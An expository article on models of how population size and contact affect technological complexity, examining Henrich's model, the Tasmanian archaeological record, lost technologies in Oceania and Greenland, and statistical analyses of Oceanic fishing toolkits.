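Several later models distinguish population size from the number of people each learner can choose from. Suppose there are 4,000 people whose skills follow Henrich's distribution, but each learner can observe only ten of them, chosen at random. The best of the ten is on average 2.3β above the mean, compared with 8.3β for the best of all 4,000. Doubling the number observed to 20 would increase the learners' advantage by 0.69β, while doubling only the population would not change it in that generation. A larger population could help later, because a rare improvement would be more likely to occur somewhere and could then spread between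 learners.

In Baldini's model, as Andersson and Read summarise it, the size of people's networks and the rate of copying error matter much more than total population. Population has a strong effect only when innovations are rare and easy to copy, because the supply of new ideas then limits progress.

Kobayashi and Aoki also distinguished the number of demonstrators from the total population, and allowed generations to overlap. Henrich and colleagues emphasise Kobayashi and Aoki's result that, in large populations, size had an even stronger effect than in Henrich's model. Andersson and Read emphasise their results that skills needed substantially smaller populations than Henrich had calculated, and that total population mattered less when learners could reach only part of a network. The two accounts are compatible because the effect of population size depends on whether learners have access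 to the rest of the population. Powell, Shennan and Thomas likewise found that movement between groups increased skill as much as enlarging a single isolated group.

Other models include limits on what people can learn. In a simulation that Mesoudi published in 2011, individuals could acquire only so much information in a lifetime and more advanced skills were harder to learn, so the growth of complexity levelled off. Larger populations still reached greater complexity, whether people copied particular techniques that worked well or copied everything from the most successful person. Andersson and Read object that Mesoudi confused how good someone is at a skill with how complicated the skill is. Experts may waste less material and fail less often, so greater expertise can reduce the resources a task requires. Andersson and Read mainly dispute why progress slows, which they would rather explain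 by improvements becoming harder to find and bringing smaller rewards.

Andersson derived another limit from a model of how viruses and other simple replicators lose genetic information. The more information a skill contains, the more chances for error. If each step has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, a learner copies a 50-step procedure perfectly about 60 percent of the time, but a 500-step procedure less than 1 percent of the time. When Andersson and Törnberg combined this limit with Henrich's model, population size was important in groups of fewer than about 15 people, but its importance fell quickly in larger groups.

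Combining inventions could instead make a large population more valuable. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 100 ideas can form 4,950. If the number of ideas grew in proportion to the population, the number of possible pairs would grow roughly with the square of the population, much faster than the logarithm in Henrich's equation. But most pairs would be useless, and somebody would have to know both ideas and try them together, so the number of possible pairs is only an upper limit on what combination can add.

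### Specialists

Specialisation complicates the link between population and skill. Henrich and colleagues object that their critics treat specialisation as a rival explanation for complex technology. They see it as a result of accumulated knowledge, because people benefit from dividing up knowledge once there is more than one person can learn. They think the oldest division of labour, between men and women in lasting couples, arose for this reason.

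But specialisation also divides the pool of learners. Andersson and Read observe that each craft then needs enough practitioners of its own. By Henrich's equation, 1,000 people who all learn the same skill can sustain a difficulty ratio, α/β, of up to 7.5. If they split into ten guilds of 100, each guild can sustain only 5.2. Specialisation therefore helps only if concentrating on one craft lowers its difficulty ratio by more than this difference. It might well do so, since an apprentice has far more time to practise a craft than somebody who must learn them all.

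Guilds are also more vulnerable. If an epidemic kills 50 people spread evenly across the population, every craft loses 5 percent of its practitioners, which makes little difference. If all 50 belong to the same guild, a census would record the same small drop in population, but the ratio the guild can sustain would fall from 5.2 to 4.5, and its hardest techniques may start to decline.

### Which predictions survive

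Henrich and colleagues argue that the result is robust because models with very different assumptions find that population size or contact matters "at least under some conditions". However, most of these models assume that learners can recognise better techniques or more skilled people, so their agreement is less independent than it appears. An important exception is Lehmann, Aoki and Feldman's model of chance loss, in which population size matters even if everyone copies a parent.

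Models in which learners can recognise skill most consistently predict that people sustain harder skills when they have more demonstrators to choose from. This holds for normal and Gumbel distributions, and when learners only sometimes find the best person, unless a skill's parts are so interdependent that copies seldom work. The prediction that hard skills disappear first is less general. It comes from models in which copying losses are larger for difficult skills. Chance can also remove an easy skill that few people practise.

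Henrich's numbers don't carry over to other models. In his model, a population needs about 2,760 learners to sustain a skill with a ratio of 8.5. In Vaesen's runs of Powell's model, adding people above about 250 brought little benefit, and Andersson and Törnberg found that the benefit tapered off above about 15. But Kobayashi and Aoki found a stronger effect than Henrich's in large populations. The models give good reason to expect very small, isolated groups to have trouble sustaining skills, but they differ on how much a population of thousands would gain by doubling.

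## Tasmania and other cases of lost technology

Henrich built his model to explain the history of Tasmania. The technology that Europeans described among the island's Aboriginal people was the simplest on record for any living people. Archaeologists later dug up kinds of tools that the Tasmanians were no longer making when Europeans arrived. Researchers disagree about how much technology the Tasmanians had lost, whether the lost skills were difficult, and whether isolation caused the loss.

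### The archaeological and historical record

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when low seas left a land bridge to the rest of Australia. Rising water later covered it. In his 2004 paper, Henrich dates the separation to between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, but in a note he puts the first break between 13,500 and 12,000 years ago, when about 60 km of sea divided the two shores. The water kept rising for another 6,000 to 7,000 years, until the strait was about 200 km wide and Tasmania had shrunk from 115,000 square kilometres to 67,800, about four-fifths the size of Ireland.

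At European contact, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people across Bass Strait had nearly all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, mounted adzes, sewn bark canoes and several kinds of net. When Oswalt compared the food-getting tools of the Tasmanians with those of 12 other foraging peoples, the Tasmanians ranked last by a wide margin.

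The best evidence that Tasmanians lost technology comes from their bone tools, which go back at least 18,000 years. From about 8,000 years ago, when the archaeological record becomes nearly continuous, these tools become fewer, cruder and less varied. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools later disappeared altogether. Henrich dates this to 3,000, 3,500 and 3,800 years ago in different passages, while Vaesen and colleagues date it to about 4,000 years ago. No European observer mentioned a bone tool. Decay is an unlikely explanation, because bone in the older layers has had longer to rot, yet more bone tools survive there.

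Stone tools went the other way. Tasmanians gradually made them smaller and finer, from materials that they brought from further away.

Fish bones declined much as bone tools did. In deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago they are so common that the archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated fish supplied 21 percent of the meat people ate, three times as much as wallabies. They then become scarcer and disappear across the island by about 3,800 years ago. European visitors wrote that Tasmanians were amazed to see them haul in large catches and refused to eat any. Henrich thinks people who grow up without fish find it disgusting, and notes that Tasmanians who enjoyed the visitors' bread also refused the butter.

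Bassett doubts that people caught these fish. The bones belong to about 30 species, but the species easiest to spear are missing, which Colley and Jones took as a sign that Tasmanians had used traps. Bassett argues that the sizes and species match what seals eat, so the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered at the site. This would also explain why the proportions of other foods hardly change when the fish disappear, even though people had supposedly lost a fifth of their meat. Henrich objects that seal bones continue up to European contact, while fish bones stop earlier. This is a serious problem for Bassett's argument, unless people began to gut their seals somewhere else.

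The evidence for warm clothing is indirect. At European contact, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins slung over the shoulders and tied with scraps of skin, and rubbed grease or ochre on their bodies. Aboriginal people in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks. Wear marks on the old Tasmanian bone tools, and ethnographers' knowledge of similar tools on the mainland, suggest that people had used some of them to make warm clothes.

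| Technology or practice | Evidence from earlier periods | At European contact | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Finds at several sites | None | Lost |
| Warm clothing | Wear marks on bone tools | Loose skins, grease and ochre | Probably lost |
| Fishing | Fish bones, possibly from seals | None | Disputed |
| Boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, fishhooks, barbed spears, hafted tools | None that Henrich cites | None | Lost or never present |

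In his abstract, Henrich lists nearly everything in the table as a likely loss. In the text he more carefully describes these as things that Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed". Either may be true of the last row, because wood and fibre seldom survive for archaeologists to find. Fishhooks are probably not a loss, since people at Bass Point on the mainland seem to have changed from spears to shell hooks long after the sea had cut Tasmania off. If a tool first appeared on the mainland after the separation, its absence from Tasmania would show what people miss out on when they lack contact with others, but not whether a small population forgets what it already knows.

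### Isolation and the comparison with Tierra del Fuego

Henrich argues that the rising sea reduced the number of people from whom Tasmanians could learn. He estimates 800 to 1,000 learners for each skill in a population of 4,000, treating the whole island as a single pool. He justifies this by citing ethnographers' descriptions of contact between groups and the speed with which European practices spread among them. The population figure may be too low. Geneticists expect a small, isolated population to diverge randomly from its relatives, but Pardoe found only weak signs of this when comparing Tasmanians with Aboriginal people from Victoria. An error here would matter little, because doubling the number of learners would raise the difficulty ratio, α/β, that they could sustain by only 0.69.

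The number of learners before the separation matters more, but nobody knows it. Henrich uses the figure of 4,000 to illustrate a shrinking pool of learners, not as an estimate for ancient Tasmania. By his figures, the land area fell by 41 percent. If the number of learners fell by the same proportion, the highest ratio they could sustain would drop by only about 0.5. The effect would be larger only if Tasmanians had previously been learning from people on the mainland. The explanation therefore depends more on the loss of contact than on the size of the island.

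Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego to show that climate did not cause the loss of technology. Tierra del Fuego is about ten degrees further south and at least as cold, wet and windy. Its Ona and Yahgan peoples were also nomadic foragers who lived on seals, birds, shellfish and land animals. They hunted with clubs, as the Tasmanians did, but also with bows and arrows, slings, bird snares, seal-hide nets and four kinds of barbed spear, one of them a harpoon with a detachable head. They wore capes of skins sewn together, leggings and moccasins. The Yahgan travelled in sewn bark canoes with well-made paddles, whereas some Tasmanians had only rough rafts that women pulled along while swimming in cold water. Fish were an important food for the Fuegians, who had no hooks but drew fish to the surface with a baited line and then speared them or grabbed them by hand.

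There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, but by Henrich's equation that would make only a small difference. He puts more weight on the Fuegians' contact with larger groups to the north, which he infers from shared styles. He also suggests their partial isolation may be why they lacked things their northern neighbours had, such as pottery, axes and fish traps.

His other comparison is with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people who lived on two islands 50 km off the north coast of Australia and had little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for last place among 23 foraging peoples in Oswalt's survey. Here too, isolation may help explain the low score, but so may living in the tropics, where Oswalt found that foragers' tools were simpler on average than in temperate climates.

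These comparisons make it hard to argue that any people on a cold coast would end up with a Tasmanian toolkit. They give weaker support to Henrich's explanation, because he chose a few peoples whose tools he already knew and judged how much contact they had partly from how similar their tools were. He also cites the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who depended on fishing at about the same latitude as southern Tasmania. This is good evidence that fishing was worthwhile in such a climate, but it gives little support to the idea that isolation makes people give up fishing, because the Chatham Islands are remote too.

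### Whether Tasmanians had good reasons to stop

Several archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians gave up some technologies because they were better off without them. Vanderwal thought that as the climate cooled, grease and ochre protected people better than clothing did. Allen thought that fish were not worth catching at that latitude when seals and mutton birds were available.

Henrich replies that Tasmanians seem to have worn warm clothing during the last ice age, when the cold was worse, and that people on the mainland and in Tierra del Fuego went on making it. The Fuegians also used grease, but they rubbed it into their robes. He also asks why people would not have kept enough skill to catch fish in a bad season. His main objection is that each of these explanations deals with only one oddity. A full account would have to show that fishing by any method, in any season and in every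 part of the island was a poor choice, and do the same for bone tools, winter clothes, durable boats and the other lost technologies.

This demand is fair for things that people are known to have stopped doing, but less fair for boomerangs or spear-throwers if Tasmanians never had them, because then there was no decision to explain. The Fuegians show that fishing can be worthwhile on a cold coast, but not whether a Tasmanian family would have got more food from a day of fishing than from a day of hunting seals. Answering that would take local evidence on catches and effort, which Henrich doesn't provide.

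The anthropologist Dwight Read made a similar criticism in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), contending that Henrich's argument did not fit the archaeological data. Henrich defended his argument, and Read replied in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that the defence failed.

### Whether bone points were hard to make

Vaesen and colleagues attack the argument more directly. They accept only the loss of bone points as certain, and they argue that these were easy to make. A person broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on something rough. After the points disappeared, Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes, waterproof shelters and some stone tools, all of which the critics judge to be harder. Tasmanians also mined and traded ochre, strung necklaces of pierced shells and held elaborate funerals. They passed down much of their knowledge in songs, dances and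 stories, some of which must have been harder to learn than how to sharpen a bone. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first, so if the critics are right, it fails for Tasmania, the case he designed it to explain.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Oswalt's counts of food-getting tools leave out baskets, shelters, necklaces and songs. The two sides also disagree about Tasmanian boats. The critics describe a seaworthy canoe, while Henrich describes a raft pulled by a swimmer, though different groups may have built different craft.

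Even so, a low score in Oswalt's survey does not answer the objection, because the prediction concerns skills that are hard to learn, and making a canoe or a basket can be hard to learn whether or not the object counts as a food-getting tool. Henrich and colleagues give a better reply in a footnote, where they say that one must consider the whole "adaptive package" to which bone tools belonged. If people used bone points to sew fitted clothes, the skill they lost may have been tailoring. Once nobody could cut and join skins well, the points would have been useless, however easy they were to make.

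This is plausible, and the wear marks lend it some support. But no clothes survive to show how difficult they were to make, and people who stopped sewing because loose skins and grease were good enough would also have stopped making awls. The loss of bone tools is therefore consistent with either a loss of skill or a choice to stop sewing. Songs don't settle the matter either. Decline in a repertoire of songs would be much harder to notice than decline in boat building, because a song can still be sung after small changes, while a badly made boat sinks.

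Nobody has measured how accurately people learn to make Tasmanian bone points, baskets or canoes. Experimenters could test this by teaching each craft to groups of novices and recording how far their work falls short of the teacher's. Until someone does, both Henrich's and his critics' rankings of these skills rest on judgement. The critics have the stronger argument on bone points alone, because the known steps for making them are few and simple, and Henrich's case depends on what people did with the points.

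Henrich and colleagues answered the rest of the 2016 critique at length but left Tasmania for a separate paper because it needed a detailed review of the evidence, adding that little in the theory depends on this example. In *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and their co-authors said they had never dismissed population size as irrelevant to cultural evolution, only as an explanation of patterns in the archaeological record. The theory can survive without Tasmania, but Tasmania can't then be used as its best-known proof.

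### The delay between isolation and loss

Bone tools disappeared from Tasmania about 8,000 years after the sea cut it off. Henrich expects a gradual decline, but his equation doesn't readily produce one this slow.

For a skill with a ratio of 8.5 and a pool of 1,000 learners, average skill falls by about one β each generation, and the best learner is 6.9β above the average. So after seven generations, or less than 200 years, the best toolmaker on the island would be no better than the average one was at the start. A period of 8,000 years spans about 320 generations.

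Either of two assumptions would make the decline slower. If learners took only 5 percent of their skill from the best person and the rest from their parents, the same fall would take about 3,400 years, which is close to the time that bone tools took to dwindle. But Henrich favoured the estimates in which parents matter little, and parents would also have to pass on their skills with no average loss. The decline would also be slow if the skill were only just too hard for the population to sustain. A pool of 1,000 can sustain a ratio of 7.48, and a skill with a ratio of 7.53 would take about 3,800 years to fall as far, but very few skills would lie in so narrow a range.

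The isolation may also have been gradual. The rising sea kept reducing Tasmania's land area until some time between 7,500 and 5,000 years ago, so the population may have kept shrinking until then. Contact with the mainland probably ended before then, since the Tiwi had little contact across a narrower strait. The archaeological record is nearly continuous only from 8,000 years ago, so earlier losses of technology could easily have gone unnoticed. Such losses would shorten the delay between isolation and the first losses, but bone tools still disappeared more than 4,000 years after the 8,000-year mark.

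Fish bones and bone tools vanish within a few centuries of each other, which is a further difficulty for the theory. If each skill had its own critical population size and rate of decline, fishing and making bone tools would be unlikely to end so close together after so many thousands of years. A link between the two skills would explain the timing, for example if people fished with bone tools, as would a change in how Tasmanians made their living.

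Other explanations also have problems. If Tasmanians had lost their skills only by chance, some of those skills should have reappeared in the archaeological record, but bone tools did not reappear for more than 3,000 years. This long absence is stronger evidence against chance than against choice, because people who have no use for a tool won't bring it back either. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* classes chance and choice as "how-possible" explanations, which describe how something could have happened. Henrich's model is also a how-possible explanation for Tasmania until someone can estimate its quantities from the island's own crafts.

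### Fire-making and the idea of a degenerate people

Some writers have claimed that Tasmanians even lost the ability to make fire, but Henrich accepts that this is uncertain at best. He traces the claim to a footnote in Plomley's edition of the journals of George Augustus Robinson, who travelled among the Tasmanians from 1829 to 1834, a generation after British settlement began. Gott investigated the evidence in 2002 and found that at least some Tasmanian groups probably could make fire when Europeans arrived. Ethnographers have also reported that other small, isolated groups, including the Siriono of Bolivia and the Andaman Islanders, lost the ability to make fire.

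Gott warns that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which applies to much of what Europeans wrote about Tasmania. A traveller who never saw anyone light a fire might only have met people who kept one burning. By Robinson's time, violence and disease had also killed many of those who could have shown him their skills. The absence of bone tools is better established, because the excavations agree with the journals.

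Europeans once regarded the Tasmanians and the Fuegians as a primitive and degenerate form of humanity. This view blamed the Tasmanians for their fate, although colonists took their land and killed many of them. Descendants of the Tasmanians still live on the island. In 1977, long after most scholars had abandoned such ideas, Jones described the island's history as a "slow strangulation of the mind".

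Henrich rejects that description, since his model assumes that all human groups have equal mental abilities. By "maladaptive" he means only that a technology gives people less benefit for the effort and resources it takes. Still, readers can easily mistake a ranking of peoples' food-getting tools for a ranking of the peoples themselves, especially when the anthropologist McGrew has used Oswalt's method to compare Tasmanians with chimpanzees. The songs, creation stories and funerals that Vaesen and colleagues describe help correct this mistake, whatever they imply about the model.

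### Lost canoes in Oceania and kayaks in Greenland

In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers published "The Disappearance of Useful Arts", in which he described how islanders in Oceania had lost canoes, pottery and the bow and arrow. Henrich retells Rivers's cases of lost canoes. The first settlers of the Torres Islands, at the northern end of Vanuatu, must have come in seaworthy boats. By the early twentieth century, the islanders had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands also went without canoes for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island had begun building them again, though not as well as before. On Mangareva, far to the east, bamboo rafts replaced ocean-going canoes.

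Economic choice is a weaker explanation here than in Tasmania. All of these islands had the necessary materials, and people surrounded by sea would almost certainly have had a use for a good boat. The losses may also have been self-reinforcing, because islanders without canoes couldn't visit the neighbours who might have taught them to build one. But Rivers's reports don't record how many boatbuilders there were or how quickly their skills declined, and Henrich admits that the evidence is too thin to favour any particular model. A few master builders might simply have died before training anyone.

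An epidemic among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland killed everyone who knew how to make kayaks, bows and arrows, and the leister, a pronged fishing spear. The survivors did without all three until migrants from Baffin Island taught them how to make them again. The causes of both the loss and the recovery are clear in this case. The Polar Inuit still needed the tools, since they took them up again once they could make them.

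The episode is good evidence that a small, isolated group can lose valuable technology and that contact can restore it. But the group lost its technology because its most skilled people died, not through the gradual decline in Henrich's equation. An ordinary drop in population that spared them would not have had the same effect.

The Polar Inuit can also be used to argue against Henrich. According to *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, they and the Angmaksalik Inuit of east Greenland both had complex implements, although each group interacted with only a few hundred people. If a group of 300 had the same proportion of learners as Henrich's Tasmania, about 75 people would be learning each skill, and by his equation they could sustain a ratio of at most 4.9. Either making a kayak is easier to learn than it looks, or the equation exaggerates how many learners a hard skill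 needs. Henrich could answer that earlier Inuit developed these tools in a much larger network and that the small groups had not been isolated long enough to lose them. But by his equation, a skill with a ratio of 8.5 would decline by more than 3β per generation among 75 learners, so the groups would have lost it quickly.

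## Toolkits on Oceanic islands

Rivers wrote about islands that had lost technologies, so his cases can't show whether small populations usually have simpler technology. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, looked for a general pattern by comparing the fishing tools of ten Oceanic societies around the time of early European contact. Two earlier statistical tests had found no link between population size and technology, but both used continental peoples for whom no contact rates were available. Islands suit the test better because the sea makes it easier to tell where one population ends and the next begins. All ten societies also took food from the sea, so they used their tools for similar tasks, and ethnographers had described how much contact each society had with others.

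### How Kline and Boyd counted tools and rated contact

Kline and Boyd collected the passages on fishing, marine foraging and fishing gear from eHRAF, an electronic archive of ethnographic writing indexed by subject, and listed every tool for getting food from the sea. They counted two tools as different types if they had different names and at least one function they didn't share, if they worked by different mechanisms, or if people made them in different ways. They also recorded how complex each tool was, which gave them a second outcome, the average number of technounits per tool.

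They rated each culture's contact as high or low based on its eHRAF summary, because no finer measure was available. The statistics course AM207 reproduces the data. The last column below shows the number of tool types predicted from population alone, using a line fitted to all ten rows.

| Society | Population | Contact | Tool types | Technounits per tool | Tool types expected from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
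| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 | 20 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 | 25 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 | 27 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 | 30 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 | 31 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 | 32 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 | 35 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 | 38 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 | 81 |

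Even on islands, it can be unclear what counts as one population. Hawaii's 275,000 people lived on several islands but count as a single society, whereas Tikopia and Santa Cruz, a few hundred kilometres apart, count as two. If Hawaiians on different islands rarely learned from one another, their effective population was smaller than the figure in the table.

### What a larger population predicts

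Kline and Boyd found that islands with small populations had simpler fishing technology. Hawaii, which had the largest population in the study, had more than five times as many tool types as Malekula, which had the smallest, and about twice as many parts per tool.

The fitted line is straight if one takes logarithms of both population and tool types. In ordinary numbers it is a curve:

T = 2.7 × P^0.27

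where T is the number of tool types and P is the population. The exponent, 0.27, determines how much difference extra people make. A tenfold larger population has 10^0.27, or about 1.9, times as many tool types. The curve gives 18 types for 1,000 people, 33 for 10,000 and 62 for 100,000. For technounits per tool the exponent is only 0.11, so a tenfold larger population has about 1.3 times as many parts in each tool, rising from 3.8 to 4.8 and then 6.2 over the same three population sizes.

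The correlation between the two logarithms is 0.81 for tool types and 0.71 for technounits. Ten unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation as strong as the first about once in 200 tries, and one as strong as the second about once in 45. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A tenfold larger population goes with 1.3 to 2.7 times as many tool types and 1.05 to 1.6 times as many technounits per tool (95 percent ranges).

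The effect of contact is harder to see. High-contact Yap had only a third more people than low-contact Santa Cruz but nearly twice as many tool types. But the Trobriand Islands also had high contact, and their 8,000 people had fewer tool types than the 1,500 on low-contact Tikopia. Four of the five high-contact societies had more tool types than expected for their population, and four of the five low-contact societies had fewer. Randomly shuffling the "high" and "low" labels would produce a split at least this favourable to the theory about one time in ten.

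Contact also seems to make no difference to the average number of technounits per tool. The average is 4.6 in high-contact societies and 5.0 in low-contact societies, and it is still slightly lower in the high-contact group after adjusting for population. If technounits reflect a tool's difficulty, the theory predicts a higher average in high-contact societies.

One possible reason is that the ratings describe contact in general. The Trobriand Islanders took part in the kula ring, a ceremonial exchange of shell ornaments, but partners in such an exchange do not necessarily teach each other to fish. Data on who learned fishing techniques from whom would allow a better test, but nobody recorded them.

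### McElreath's models of counts

Richard McElreath made the ten societies well known among statisticians by using them as a running example in his textbook *Statistical Rethinking*. Its chapter *Counting and Classification* introduces Poisson regression, a method for counts that have no known maximum, such as the number of tool types in a society. The method assumes that each society's count varies randomly around an expected value, with a variance equal to that value. An island with an expected count of 36 would therefore usually have between 30 and 42 tool types.

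*Poisson Regression*, a set of course notes based on the book, explains the choices behind the island model. The model uses the logarithm of population because the theory is about orders of magnitude. It also pulls the estimates towards modest values, since a model with several parameters could otherwise fit chance variation in the ten data points. It includes an interaction between population and contact so that population can have a larger effect in societies with high contact.

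A Poisson fit to the table, without the interaction or any shrinkage of the estimates, again gives an exponent of 0.27. High-contact societies have about 35 percent more tool types than low-contact societies of the same size, with a 95 percent range of 8 to 68 percent. That range is too narrow because the islands vary more than a Poisson model allows. For example, the model predicts 37 tool types in the Trobriand Islands, give or take 6, but the table lists 19. Estimating the scatter from the data widens the range for contact to between 11 percent fewer tool types and twice as many, which includes no difference. Something besides population, contact and chance must affect the counts. Ethnographers may have described some islands' gear more fully than others'.

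The interaction is even less certain. When the two groups are fitted separately, the exponent is 0.33 for the high-contact societies and 0.26 for the low-contact ones, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. But even with the Poisson model's narrow margins, the 95 percent range for the difference runs from −0.27 to 0.41. The high-contact populations are too similar in size to show its effect, since the largest has less than four times as many people as the smallest, compared with 250 times among the low-contact societies.

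Interactions also make the estimates easy to misread. StatisticalRethinkingJulia's *oceanic tool complexity*, a version of the example in another programming language, deliberately shows a "bad" model that uses the logarithm of population without first subtracting its average. The coefficient for contact then describes a society of one person, whose log population is zero. In the table's data, this coefficient is negative, so a reader who looked only at it would conclude that contact reduces the number of tools. The model predicts the opposite for every island in the table, because the curves for high and low contact cross at about 120 people, far below the smallest real population. At 8,000 people, the high-contact curve is a third higher.

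### Gaining and losing tools

A regression describes a pattern without explaining how it arose. McElreath therefore also treats the number of tools as a balance between gains and losses:

ΔT = αP^β − γT

Here ΔT is the change in the number of tool types over some period. The society gains αP^β types, so β measures how strongly invention depends on population, and it loses a fixed share, γ, of those it already has. (α and β have nothing to do with the copying errors in Henrich's model.) The number of tool types settles where gains equal losses, at

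T = αP^β/γ

This has the same form as the curve fitted to the table, with β as the exponent and α/γ in place of 2.7. Giving societies with high and low contact their own values of α and β produces the same curves as the Poisson model with an interaction, so the estimates can differ only because of McElreath's starting assumptions. The advantage is that each number now has a meaning. For example, an exponent of 0.27 means that a population ten times as large invents, or adopts, about 1.9 times as many tools in a given period.

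But the island data can't show whether large populations had more tools because they invented more or because they forgot less. A society that gains two tool types per generation and loses 10 percent of its stock settles at 20 types, and so does one that gains four and loses 20 percent. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) gives both more invention and less forgetting as reasons to expect an effect of population. McElreath's equation gives every society the same rate of loss, so it attributes the whole effect to gains. Assuming equal rates of loss is convenient but contrary to Henrich's emphasis on how small societies lose skills.

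Population size can have a far larger effect than the one seen on these islands if it influences both the invention and the loss of tools. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, a 2017 model of cultural contact, the rate of invention rises with population while each tool's chance of being lost falls. If these are proportional to N and 1/N, where N is population size, the number of tools settles at a level proportional to N². When people also combine existing tools into new ones, it is proportional to N⁴. A population ten times larger would then have 100 times as many tools, or 10,000 times as many with combination, compared with 1.9 times in Oceania.

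The model is mainly meant to show that joining two populations can produce more tools than the two had separately, and this result doesn't depend on the exact powers. But the number of fishing tools clearly did not grow the way the model describes. The number of useful ways to catch a fish may be limited, or people may have had no time to maintain more gear. The island data support an effect of population with steeply diminishing returns, and they count against models in which a toolkit grows faster than the population.

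### Islands that resemble their neighbours

Ordinary regression treats the ten societies as independent, but neighbouring islands may have similar tools for reasons unrelated to population. *Gaussian Processes* (Stansbury, 2024), a version of McElreath's lecture on the problem, gives materials and weather as examples of influences that nearby islands share. Neighbours may also share inventions. In a diagram in *Lecture 16 Notes*, another account of the lecture, the unmeasured influences affect population as well as tools. A rich reef, for example, could feed more people and also make a wider range of fishing gear useful. Population and tools would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

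McElreath's solution is to give each society its own adjustment, up or down, and to assume that the adjustments are more alike for islands that are closer together. This is called a Gaussian process. In the version he uses, the similarity between two islands depends on the square of the distance between them:

K = η² exp(−ρ²D²)

K is the covariance between two islands' adjustments, D is the distance between them, η² sets how large the adjustments can be, and ρ² sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. If the correlation were 0.5 at 1,000 km, it would be 0.84 at 500 km and 0.06 at 2,000 km. The model estimates η², ρ² and the effect of population together from the data, so it can attribute part of the pattern to location.

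The three smallest societies, Malekula, Tikopia and Santa Cruz, all lie within about 650 km of one another, and all three had low contact. If something about that part of the Pacific kept toolkits small, it would appear in an ordinary regression as an effect of population.

A rough check is to assume that the three societies are so alike that they count as one observation, and to replace them with their average. The exponent falls from 0.27 to 0.24, and its 95 percent range widens from 0.11 to 0.43 to 0.02 to 0.46. So the link between population and tools probably isn't just a peculiarity of that area, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be if all ten societies were independent. Neither this check nor a Gaussian process removes influences that differ between distant islands, such as reef quality.

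### Whether the pattern supports Henrich's model

In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Read denies that the Oceanic data support Henrich's model. He argues that the model rests on an invalid assumption and that, among hunter-gatherers, tool complexity depends on a combination of risk and how many times people move each year. It is hard to see how this alternative would explain the islands, where people farmed as well as fished. A foraging band's moves between camps have no obvious equivalent on Tikopia.

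Read's title goes too far if it applies to the table, because population does predict the number of tools there. But he can accept the correlation and still reject Henrich's explanation of it. Henrich's equation gives the hardest skill that a population can sustain, not the number of tools it will have. To predict the number of tools from it, we would need to know how many useful fishing tools there are at each level of difficulty. Other models also predict that larger populations will have more tools, including models in which small populations lose tools purely by chance, so the correlation supports all these explanations about equally.

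Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialisation could explain Kline and Boyd's result instead. Larger societies tend to have a more complex social organisation, and often more specialists. The specialists' extra practice and the greater variety of crafts could make these societies' tools more complex even if Henrich's mechanism played no part. Since Kline and Boyd did not control for specialisation, Vaesen and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't necessarily support the theory.

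The objection is sound against Henrich's mechanism. It is weaker against the broader claim that population affects technology, because population may do so partly through specialisation. If a larger population allows more specialists, and specialists make more kinds of tools, then a regression that controlled for specialisation would remove a real effect of population and make it look as if size didn't matter. Henrich and colleagues would probably welcome this interpretation, since they regard specialisation as a product of accumulated knowledge.

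Researchers could learn more by separating the tools that ordinary households made for themselves from those that specialists made than by adding a control. If large populations also had more household-made hooks, nets and traps, specialists couldn't be the whole explanation. Vaesen and colleagues would have a strong case if the difference came entirely from specialists' gear. The ethnographic accounts that Kline and Boyd used might contain enough detail to separate the tools this way on some islands.

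### Separating size from contact

Hawaii has more influence on the results than any other society, and it accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of population. But the relationship between population and tool types remains without it. The exponent rises from 0.27 to 0.34, so a tenfold larger population has about 2.2 times as many tool types, though the 95 percent range is now very wide, from 1.1 to 4.4. The result for technounits depends more on Hawaii. Without it, the correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.60, and nine unrelated pairs would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in 11.

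More importantly, Hawaii helps separate the effects of population size and contact. Among the other nine societies, those with high contact also tend to be larger, and the correlation between contact and the logarithm of population is 0.59. Adding Hawaii, which is both huge and isolated, lowers the correlation to 0.05. Without Hawaii, neither effect can be distinguished from zero in a model that includes both factors, because Malekula and Tikopia could have had few tools either because they were small or because they were isolated.

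Hawaii fits the theory rather well. It had 71 tool types, whereas a prediction from population alone, based on the other nine societies, is 110. Taking into account Hawaii's little contact with other societies lowers the prediction to 66. This is close to the actual number, but the margin of error runs from about 9 types to nearly 480, so luck explains much of the match.

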